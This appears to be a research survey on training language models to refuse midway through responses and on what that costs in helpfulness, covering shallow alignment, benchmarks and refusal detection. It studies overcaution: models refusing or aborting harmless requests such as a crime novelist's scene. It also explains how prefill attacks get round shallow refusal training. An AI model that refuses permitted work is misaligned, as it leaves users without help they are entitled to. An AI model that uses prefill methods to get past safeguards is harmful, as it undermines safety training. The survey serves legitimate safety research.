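# Helpfulness costs of training language models to refuse partway through a response

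## What it means to train a model to refuse partway through

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline harmful requests. This safety training usually teaches a model to refuse in the first words of its reply. Since 2024, several research groups have also tried to train models to stop and refuse after they have begun to answer, so that a harmful opening does not commit them to a harmful answer. Such mid-response refusals protect against people who trick a model into starting a harmful answer. But the training may also make the model less helpful to everyone else. It may break off good answers, refuse more harmless requests, or write and follow instructions less well than before.

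### How a model learns to refuse

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the reply so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The model computes these probabilities the same way whether it produced the earlier tokens or someone else inserted them.

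Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Developers then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, they collect pairs of prompts and good responses and adjust the model so that each token of the response becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a second model to people's rankings and trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Safety is only one part of this training. *Alignment Pretraining*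 (2026), which follows the published recipe of the open model OLMo 3, reports 2.1 million examples for the supervised stage and 150,000 preference pairs, with safety data alongside chat, mathematics and logic puzzles.

Standard refusal training uses the same machinery. The developer pairs a harmful request q with a refusal r and minimises the loss that *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) writes as

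L = −Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the refusal. The formula itself is indifferent to where in a reply a refusal belongs. The position comes from the data, in which the refusal always stands at the start.

A model that refuses at the start of a response can base that decision only on the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI's models traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, and that the resulting behavior could be brittle. They asked o3, one of the company's reasoning models, two questions that sought the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

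The method still works well against plain harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo 3 at different stages of training on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% for the final Instruct version.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow if training has changed the base model mainly over the first few tokens of its output, just enough to bring on a basic refusal. Their argument starts from the way probabilities multiply in a text that grows token by token. For a harmful request x and a particular harmful answer h with tokens h₁ … hₙ,

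P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁).

Training can reduce the left-hand side to zero by lowering only the first factor. In the extreme case, P(h₁ | x) is 0 while the second factor is still 1, so the model never gives this answer on its own but always gives it once the first token is in place. Only sending harmful requests and examining the replies cannot distinguish this model from one that would also avoid completing the harmful answer after its first token.

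A prefill is text placed at the start of a model's response that the model must continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can supply one. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the openings of harmful answers, the attack success rate of aligned models (the share of harmful requests that yielded a harmful answer) rose from near zero to over 50%.

Those models were from the Llama 2 generation, but newer ones have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They counted a refusal only if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a reply that turned harmless without such a phrase was counted as a failure to refuse. That seems unlikely to explain a drop of ninety points.

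Qi and colleagues ran two further tests of the mechanism. In the first, they took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared an aligned model's predictions for each token with those of its base model. The two models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The second test used the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 5.4% when its reply had to open with "I cannot fulfill". The base model can already finish a refusal, so safety training need only supply the opening.

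Conversely, a model that does not refuse at once seldom refuses at all. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* counted refusals across 800 harmful queries under six kinds of attack. The smaller of two Llama 3 chat models refused 478 times within its first five tokens and twice after that. The larger model's counts were 441 and two.

Models seldom refuse partway through a response, partly because their training includes few examples of it. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then apologise, so the supervised data contain no late refusals. RLHF scores replies that the model produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful opening that a low score could correct.

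*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes a prediction little if the model is already nearly certain of it. If the base model, some way into a refusal, gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of that prediction, which determines how training changes the model, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how sharply the model's raw scores respond to its parameters. The bound holds at the beginning of training and assumes a near-certainty that does not occur in real text. Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended language, and they present their measurements on two Llama models as support for a weaker version of the claim.

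*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the same concentration to the structure of the loss, because an early token influences every later prediction and so receives gradient from many terms, while a late token contributes only to its own term. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a refusal placed in the middle of a harmful answer. Such a refusal should train the model weakly if the structural explanation is right, because it comes late, but strongly if Lyu and colleagues are right, because the base model does not expect it there.

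### Four ways to train a later stop

Qi and colleagues call the opposite condition deep safety alignment. It requires that P(h₍>k₎ | x, h₍≤k₎), the probability of the remaining harmful text once the first k tokens are in place, stay low for every k, or at least for every k up to some large value. One reason to want this is to make the model resist prefills. Another is that a half-written answer can reveal a harm that the wording of the request concealed, as o3's two questions suggest.

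Four methods recur in the literature. The simplest, from Qi and colleagues, is to fine-tune on recovery examples, which are texts made of a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* adds a term to the loss that raises the probability of the word "sorry" after every token of a harmful answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, train the model to emit a special reset token and then write a fresh response. When the token appears, the serving software discards what the model has written so far. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, change the model's internal representations, the numerical states from which it computes the next token. They push the representations that accompany harmful text away from their original values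 until the harmful answer breaks down.

Recovery examples also provide some evidence in the dispute over gradients. Training on only 256 of them, mixed with ordinary instructions, was enough for Qi and colleagues to change a model's predictions even deep into harmful answers, which fits the view that surprise matters more than position.

Retraining for late refusals is one of several responses to shallow alignment. *Any-Depth Alignment* leaves the model's parameters unchanged and interrupts generation at intervals to check whether the model should refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early, but replaces the opening words of a refusal with an explicit assessment and decision before the answer begins.

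### What a harmless request can lose

Suppose a crime novelist asks a model for a scene of about 800 words in which a woman poisons her business partner at dinner. The victim narrates, and the reader should realize what is happening before he does. The novelist doesn't need a real recipe for poison. The request is harmless, but it mentions poison and murder, and a good answer will include more about both than the request does.

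The model may refuse at once, so that a user who asked for a scene gets only an apology. This is the familiar form of over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. Standard refusal training also causes over-refusal, so only the increase over that level counts as an effect of mid-response training.

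The model may instead begin the scene properly. The guests sit down and pass the wine, the woman's hand moves to her pocket, and the next sentence is "I cannot continue with this request." This is a spurious abort, a mid-response refusal that breaks off a harmless answer. It is also a form of over-refusal, but it leaves the novelist with half a scene, which may be of some use even though it stops at the part she wanted the scene for. If the counts of late refusals above carry over to harmless requests, standard refusal training almost never causes spurious aborts.

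A truncated answer stops without an apology. In the novelist's dinner scene, for example, the text might end as the victim lifts his glass. Training that disrupts internal representations seems the most likely cause, because it doesn't have to teach the model specific words to replace the harmful ones. Zou and colleagues describe redirecting harmful states towards "incoherent or refusal representations". Such training might also make the prose break down into disconnected words, and the novelist couldn't use anything after that point.

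A model that deliberately leaves out a detail but finishes its answer has not refused partway. If she had asked for the exact poison and dose, a model might have written the whole scene and kept the chemistry vague, which might still have annoyed her. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to give partial answers of this kind, which they call safe-completions. Their reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe reply earns nothing and a bare refusal earns little.

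A model trained with a reset token can also restart needlessly. It writes a third of the scene, emits the token, then starts over and writes the whole scene. The novelist gets everything she asked for, but later. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, backtracking increased the average wait for the first useful text by about a second on prompts chosen to test safety, where resets were frequent. If the restart ends in a refusal, the software discards the good opening, and the novelist sees exactly what she would have seen if the model had refused at the start.

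Finally, the model may finish the scene without refusing but write it worse than it would have before fine-tuning. The scene might be 500 words when she asked for 800, stop treating the victim as the narrator halfway through, or describe the poisoning so cautiously that there is no suspense. Any such damage comes from fine-tuning's effect on the model's writing in general, so it could also appear in a scene about a wedding.

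The novelist would notice a refusal or a spurious abort immediately, and could complain or rephrase her request. She would notice most truncated answers, though a scene that breaks off at the raised glass might pass for a deliberate ending. A restart would seem like a pause, if she noticed it at all, unless the software displays text as the model writes it, in which case she would see a passage disappear. She would probably attribute a weaker scene to the model's ordinary limits, since she has never seen what the same model would have written without the extra training. User complaints and refusal counts therefore won't reveal this drop in quality. Detecting it requires giving both versions of the model the same request and comparing their answers.

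## Why the learned refusal fires on harmless text

A recovery example doesn't mark which of the words before the refusal made it right. Suppose a user asks how to poison a colleague, and the harmful opening uses numbered steps to name a toxin, give a dose and suggest putting it in a drink. A person would stop there because someone intends to kill. But the toxin, the dose, the drink and the numbered steps also come before the refusal. Any of them would help the model predict it, and fine-tuning lowers the loss whichever one the model uses.

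The model learns to weigh the intent above the toxin only if the training data also include texts that mention toxins and continue without refusing. Ordinary utility data include few of these. Requests for recipes and travel advice teach the model not to refuse everything, but it can learn that and still stop at every toxin. The novelist's dinner scene includes a toxin and a drink. A medical answer about overdoses has to include the dangerous dose, a chemistry answer may give quantities for a reagent that can kill, and a security answer often explains how an intruder gets into a server before explaining how to keep him out. All of these look more like the harmful openings than the travel advice does.

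This argument is based on what the training data contain. Experiments support the claim that models learn to refuse in response to harmless cues in harmful requests. It is mostly inference that they also learn such cues from harmful response openings, then stop when the cues appear in their own writing.

### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) define a refusal trigger as whatever remains of a harmful training request once the harmful intent is removed. To extract the triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each request and keep its harmless events. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less like the original. The last version of the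 filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

The training loss had two parts:

L = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests).

With α = 1, the model is trained only on refusals and learns to refuse nearly everything. A version of Llama 3 that rarely refused before training then refused every trigger and 96% of the loosest paraphrases, so we can learn little about cues from this result. In the more informative runs, with α = 0.2, the model refused 71.4% of the triggers and 45.4% of the loosest paraphrases, up from 3.6% and 2.0% before training. Refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the training requests, but even a vague question about documents in an office was far more likely to be refused than before.

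Xue and colleagues also tried something close to recovery examples. They trained Llama 2 on refusals that followed a short affirmative opening. With α = 0.2, its refusal rate rose from 22.2% to 66.9% on the triggers and from 3.2% to 31.7% on the loosest paraphrases. Moving the refusal a few words later evidently doesn't stop a model from learning triggers in the request. It is unclear whether the model also learned triggers in the opening. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases and did not record where in the reply these appeared, so all of the refusals may have come at the start.

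The proposed remedy is to use the triggers as the harmless half of the training data. That half usually comes from a general instruction set such as Alpaca, which supplied about 22,000 examples in the comparison runs, whereas the triggers supplied 248. The results below are percentages for Llama 2 with the delayed refusals. The attack prefilled the start of the response.

| Harmless training data | Refusals: everyday requests (Koala) | Refusals: harmless counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | Refusals: school mathematics (GSM8K) | Refusals: database queries (SQL-1K) | Attack success rate (HEx-PHI) |
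|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.8 | 56 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 62.4 |
| Alpaca | 33.3 | 92 | 51.2 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Triggers | 12.2 | 39 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

Using the triggers as harmless data removed most of the extra refusals and reduced protection only slightly. The data has to match the triggers closely, though. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless data for Llama 3 from paraphrases that dropped a single element of each trigger, the refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, close to the 57.2% with Alpaca.

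Words such as "inject" and "drop" are ordinary in database work but alarming elsewhere, which could account for the refused queries. School arithmetic contains no such words, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused half of it, perhaps because it had learned to refuse whatever didn't resemble Alpaca. The refusal rates reported from before training also look doubtful. Xue and colleagues report that Llama 2, before they trained it, refused 4.9% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* reports that the same 7-billion-parameter chat model complied with only 26.5% of a large sample from that set. The second figure comes from an AI judge, and a model can fail to help without using a stock refusal phrase, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

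If the finding does carry over to refusals later in a response, rewritten requests alone would probably not be enough. The matching data would have to be finished answers, such as complete poisoning scenes, toxicology explanations and vulnerability reports, so that the model also sees dark passages that continue without a refusal.

The wording of the refusals used in training also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the structure of the responses to the harmful ones. These responses combined a stock sentence ("I'm unable to assist with that request") with an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming questions in XSTest when the stock sentence came first, 58% when it came in the middle of the explanation,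 60% when it came last, and 71% when it was removed. In all four cases, the model complied with between 2% and 6% of plainly harmful requests.

An explanation that leads to a refusal objects to the request from its first word, unlike a harmful answer that stops partway, so this result doesn't show that later refusals reduce helpfulness less. The lesson about stock phrases seems more likely to transfer. Kim and Kim argue that models learn to associate a formula repeated across hundreds of examples with surface features of the prompts. They found that explanations that named the harmful act ("counterfeiting money is illegal") led to fewer false refusals than explanations that referred to "this kind of behavior" (80% of XSTest answered, against 66%). Recovery examples usually end with a similar stock phrase. Naming what had gone wrong in the half-written answer might help the model associate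 stopping more strongly with the harm, though Kim and Kim did not test this.

### Why correct labels are not enough

Training on a few correctly answered examples of alarming but harmless prompts doesn't always stop a model from refusing similar prompts. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, the training set had 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, also with answers. Half of those 100 came from OR-Bench-Hard. After plain fine-tuning on this set, Gemma-7B complied with 58.1% of the remaining OR-Bench-Hard prompts, down from 62.3%.

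The paper explains this by following what a training step on harmful prompts does to a harmless one. Take a harmless prompt x with a helpful answer y and a possible refusal y′, and define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log P(y′ | x) − log P(y | x).

Let g′ be the gradient of the loss for the refusal, g the gradient of the loss for the helpful answer, and ḡ the average gradient over the harmful examples. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the preference by approximately

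Δm ≈ η ⟨g′ − g, ḡ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. So if ḡ lines up better with g′ than with g, each step on harmful prompts pushes the harmless prompt towards refusal, even though its own label is correct.

One reason to expect that alignment is that refusals resemble one another, so the gradients from harmful examples concentrate in a few directions, while those from helpful answers spread out. In three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, a small set of directions (ten in the main experiments) held between 82% and 89% of the energy of the average harmful gradient. A sufficient condition for the push towards refusal held for 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts tested. However, the formula predicted poorly which prompts would move most, with a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37 between predicted and measured changes.

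The model's internal representations may also help explain these refusals. At layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a two-dimensional projection separated harmful prompts from harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but the two groups increasingly overlapped in later layers. This is suggestive at most, because the groups could still be separate in dimensions the projection doesn't show.

The remedy, called GOAL, addresses both parts of the problem. A contrastive loss pushes the two groups of representations apart, and a projection removes the part of each harmless-but-alarming example's gradient that lies in the refusal directions. For roughly 70% to 76% of the prompts, the removed part would have raised the probability of the refusal by more than that of the helpful answer. GOAL lifted Gemma-7B's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard to 70.1%, and plain fine-tuning on correct labels accounted for none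 of that gain. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, plain fine-tuning accounted for most of the gain, raising compliance from 26.5% to 66.0%. GOAL added another 11 points, and the model's safety score on JailbreakBench stayed at 96%.

During safety training, a model can also temporarily refuse prompts that contain no alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model through this training and found that its probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

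None of this work covers refusals partway through a response. The algebra would still hold if x were a request plus half an answer, because it doesn't depend on what the text is. But the measurements might not hold, because harmful openings are longer and more varied than harmful requests, so their gradients might agree less, although the refusals that follow them are just as repetitive.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tried to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones using the model's internal state at different depths in the response. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the state at the last word written distinguished them less reliably as the response grew longer. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the state there, a linear classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time. The model's state evidently contains the information, but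 it is hard to read at ordinary words, where a mid-response refusal has to begin. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was not specially trained to refuse late in a response, and such training might make the distinction easier to read at those words.

### More chances to stop

A model that can refuse at any point, and not only in its first few words, has a chance to go wrong at every token. If the probability of a spurious abort is h at each token, and the same throughout, then the probability of breaking off an answer of T tokens is

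1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

An error rate too small to notice in short replies can become a nuisance in long ones. If h were 0.00002, an illustrative figure not drawn from any experiment, the model would break off 0.2% of 100-token answers and 3.9% of 2,000-token answers. For the novelist's 800 words, or about 1,100 tokens, the figure would be 2.2%.

The assumption of a constant h is weak, because if the learned cues cause the aborts, the risk should be concentrated where the cues are. If hₜ is the risk at token t, the probability of an abort is 1 − Π(1 − hₜ), which is close to the sum of the hₜ when the risks are small. Suppose the risk in a 2,000-token story is 0.0004 per token in a 100-token poisoning passage and zero elsewhere. The total is again 3.9%, but another thousand tokens of dinner conversation would add nothing, while a second such passage would almost double the risk. On this view, the risk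 depends on the amount of dark material, and length matters only because longer answers have room for more of it.

The chance of a refusal at each token also depends on the text before it. If the model has written one murder in a story without refusing, that is evidence that it is writing fiction, so it may be less likely to refuse at the next murder. But the dark material may instead accumulate until the text resembles a harmful answer, making a refusal more likely. The cues argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

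The way the software picks tokens also matters. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model refuses whenever a refusal is the most probable continuation and never when its probability is only 0.00002. Many services sample at random after discarding the least likely tokens, which would also remove a risk as small and uniform as the one in the formula, leaving only the risk at the few points where a refusal has become fairly likely. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* used greedy decoding, as did Kim and Kim, so their tests could not have revealed rare refusals that appear only in sampling.

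### What a false alarm commits the model to

A false alarm does harm only if the model then stops answering. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SAFEPATH* with a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to begin its reasoning on harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first", and did not train the text that followed. The training set had only 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems. They then repeated the training with two blunter phrases, "I think it's a harmful request" and "I can't answer this question for safety reasons".

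| Phrase taught | MATH500 (% correct) | GPQA (% correct) | AIME 2024 (% correct) | Harmful responses on BeaverTails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 | 36.2 |
| Safety first | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 7.7 |
| Harmful request | 47.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 2.7 |
| Can't answer | 75.8 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 2.0 |

MATH500 and AIME contain mathematics problems and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, none of which call for a refusal. Jeung and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning that ended too early, and give an example in which all three models receive the same currency conversion problem. The two models with blunt phrases label the problem harmful or unanswerable and stop. The third generates its safety phrase, continues and reaches the right answer.

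The soft phrase appeared on average 0.22 times per MATH500 problem, although the training had attached it only to harmful prompts. If every appearance had ended the answer, the model would have lost at most about 20 points from its original 90.4. The model that learned to write "I can't answer" lost 14.6 points, which would fit a similar rate of false alarms if each one ended the answer. But the paper does not give that model's false alarm rate or count how many wrong answers came from early stops. The caution phrase also reduced helpfulness nearly three times as much as the outright refusal, with a similar effect on harmful responses, so the firmness of the wording can't be the whole explanation.

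In this experiment, the phrase came at the start of the reasoning during training, so the results don't show how often a refusal taught after a harmful opening would misfire. They are relevant to what the model writes after a misfire. A model can still naturally go on to solve the problem after "Let's think about safety first", but after "I can't answer this question" it will likely keep refusing. Recovery examples end in the second kind of sentence, so if a model trained on them refuses by mistake in the middle of the novelist's scene, it probably won't finish the scene.

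### Direct tests

Searches turned up no experiment that gives a model trained for late refusals long, harmless tasks in dark fiction, medicine, chemistry or security and measures how often it refuses partway through. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse mid-response. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. On seven general benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge, its refusal rate on harmless questions was within half a percentage point of the original model's. On XSTest, the rate fell slightly, from 14.0% to 12.8%.

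This is good evidence that such training need not produce refusals everywhere. Gemma refused none of the GSM8K school arithmetic problems, while the Llama 2 model refused half of them. Both had learned to refuse after an affirmative or harmful opening, so the difference presumably lies in the models, the data mixture or the weight on refusals. But the benchmarks give a model little opportunity to abort a harmless response. MMLU includes questions on medicine and computer security, but they are multiple-choice and can be answered with a single letter. The questions in XSTest contain alarming words, but most need only a short, innocent reply.

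Even a test with suitable prompts can miss the effect if it cuts the answers short. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) measured refusals after training a model on 465 preference pairs, with replies limited to 200 tokens. Of the replies to harmless prompts, about 41% were refusals and 70% reached the limit, so we can't tell whether the model would have finished the replies that were cut off. With the illustrative h above, only 0.4% of answers would break within 200 tokens, a tenth of the rate at 2,000 tokens. A test can also miss the effect if it includes too few answers. If the true rate for the novelist's scene were 2.2%, a test of 100 such scenes would contain no broken ones about one time in nine.

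## How the loss of helpfulness is measured

Researchers usually run standard benchmarks rather than have people compare a model's answers from before and after it is trained to refuse partway through a response. Benchmarks are cheaper and let researchers compare their figures with those from other studies, but they differ a great deal in which losses they detect.

### Quality, instructions and correct answers

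Six widely used tests of general ability work as follows.

| Benchmark | Contents | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 everyday instructions | A judge model compares each answer with a reference model's answer; the score is the share of wins |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | A judge model grades each answer from 1 to 10 |
| IFEval | 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count or a fixed closing phrase | A program checks whether the answer complies |
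| MMLU | About 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects | Share of correct letters |
| GSM8K | 1,319 school mathematics problems | Share of correct final numbers |
| HumanEval | 164 short programming tasks | Share of programs that pass a set of tests |

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are the most likely to detect a scene that has become dull or lost its narrator, because the judge sees the whole answer. Rare aborts barely change their scores. Suppose a model breaks off 2% of its AlpacaEval answers, or 16 of 805, and would otherwise have won half of those comparisons. Losing all 16 lowers its win rate by one point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a win rate near 50%. On MT-Bench, an abort that lowers one grade from 8 to 2 lowers the average over 160 answers by 0.04.

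Judge models also tend to favour long answers, so a model that has learned to pad its replies can offset the wins it loses through aborts. A later version of AlpacaEval corrects for this by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. But aborted answers are short, so the correction may attribute part of their losses to length and understate how much aborts reduce helpfulness.

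IFEval would fail a 500-word scene if the prompt asked for 800 words. It would also fail many aborted responses, since they tend to have too few words and no closing phrase. But it doesn't measure the quality of a story, and few of its prompts lead to dark subject matter.

The knowledge, mathematics and code tests show whether fine-tuning has damaged what the model knows or how well it reasons, but they reveal little about aborts. Researchers often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, in which case the model writes nothing and cannot abort. On GSM8K the model writes several lines, but an abort before the final number is marked wrong, the same as an arithmetic error.

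Fluency measures are mostly versions of perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)).

Lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better. One approach is to measure the perplexity of the trained model's answers under a second model. This detects prose that has broken down into disconnected words, but it can easily miss a spurious abort, because "I cannot continue with this request" is fluent and predictable English.

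The other approach is to compute the trained model's own perplexity on a fixed, harmless text. Suppose the model now has a 30% probability of starting a refusal at one point in a 1,000-token story, and the probabilities of all ordinary continuations shrink in proportion. The true next token keeps 0.7 of its former probability, which raises the perplexity of the whole story by only 0.04%. That increase is too small to notice, but a model that reached the same point while sampling would break off the story 30% of the time.

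### Over-refusal sets

To test whether models refuse harmless requests, researchers use prompts that sound more harmful than they are. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, definitions and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that a model can't look well calibrated by answering everything. Annotators labelled each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate, so the test doesn't measure the quality of answers.

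XSTest is small, and each of its prompts is only one sentence long. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) provides 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones, and three other models then voted on which were safe enough to keep. *OR-Bench* also includes 600 harmful prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000 safe prompts, each of which at least three leading models had refused.

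That selection rule inflates refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as the better guide to normal use. They also instructed Mixtral to avoid fictional framing, because its first attempts often turned a crime into a film scene. The set therefore deliberately leaves out most requests like the novelist's.

Newer work has begun to report partial refusals separately. *UpSafe°C* (2025) gives these percentages for the hard subset of OR-Bench:

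| Model | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 71.57 | 2.20 | 26.23 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.13 | 0.98 | 39.88 |
| Proposed method | 60.19 | 9.70 | 30.11 |

The proposed method beats ordinary fine-tuning by almost ten points when measured by full refusals, but by only one point when measured by complete answers. The same pattern appears, less sharply, on 1,000 prompts from the newer MORBench. Partial refusals on OR-Bench had a median length of 2,227 characters, compared with 2,787 for full answers and 48 for full refusals. They therefore contained a good deal of text, though *UpSafe°C* cautions that the text may not have been useful.

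A spurious abort fits awkwardly into these categories. Röttger and colleagues define partial refusal as any combination of refusing and complying, which covers it, but in their examples the model objects first and then answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which 2 means limited compliance and 3 means a clear refusal with little usable content. A dinner scene that stops just before the poisoning could get either grade. Recording where in the response the refusal began would show what happened, but none of these scales does so.

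### How a detector recognises a refusal

The simplest detector looks for stock phrases. Röttger and colleagues tested one that counted a response as a refusal if it started with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or something similar, and compared its results with their own labels and with GPT-4's judgments. Each pair of numbers in the table gives full refusals, then partial refusals, as percentages of the 250 safe prompts.

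| Model | Human labels | Phrase at the start | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38 + 21.6 | 48.4 | 30.4 + 5.6 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14 + 15.6 | 26.8 | 12.4 + 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2 | 13.2 | 6.4 + 0 |

All three methods identify the same model as refusing most, but the phrase detector overcounts GPT-4's refusals, partly because it flags replies such as "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". A bigger problem for measuring refusals partway through a response is that a detector that checks only the start will count every spurious abort as a full answer. GPT-4, used as a judge, was given the whole response but flagged only about a quarter of the partial refusals that people found in Llama 2. Those were mostly easy to detect, with the objection at the start.

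Searching the entire response for refusal phrases would find refusals that begin partway through, but it would also flag a fictional narrator who gasps "I cannot breathe". The phrases also go out of date. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, and Llama-3.1-8B used a similarly fixed formula, while newer models give reasons and vary their wording.

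The choice of refusal detector can greatly change a result. Cui and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge, found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 87.4% of the prompts in the hard subset of OR-Bench. That makes the 4.9% that Xue and colleagues got by matching stock phrases look even less credible.

Modern judge models agree closely about refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two judges from different developers label the responses of 21 open-weight models. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. They disagreed most about responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's harmful-compliance rate was ten times the other's. A comparison's safety results may therefore be less reliable than its helpfulness results.

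The denominators of refusal rates also need checking. The XSTest rates in that audit are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 19 of the 250 safe prompts, and its rate is 7.6%, not the 4.22% they report.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, capped responses at 128 tokens, even fewer than the 200 mentioned earlier. The short cap suited their question, which was whether refusals at the start of a response survive random sampling. At a very high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens much more likely, 8% of the refusals disappeared. The effect seems small at ordinary temperatures. When Cui and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, Llama 2's refusal rate changed by about two points. Sampling could matter more for aborts, which have many more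 chances to occur.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

A developer can nearly always make a model safer by making it refuse more, so a safety figure is hard to interpret without a helpfulness figure from the same model. A trade-off curve shows both. To draw one, a researcher trains models at several values of one setting, such as the share of recovery examples in the training data, then measures each model's safety and helpfulness and plots them as one point.

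One setting dominates another if its S and H are both at least as high and at least one of them is higher. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a developer should choose among those. If the measurements are noisy, the frontier makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because settings that scored high by luck are more likely to be on it, so it is worth testing the chosen settings again on new prompts.

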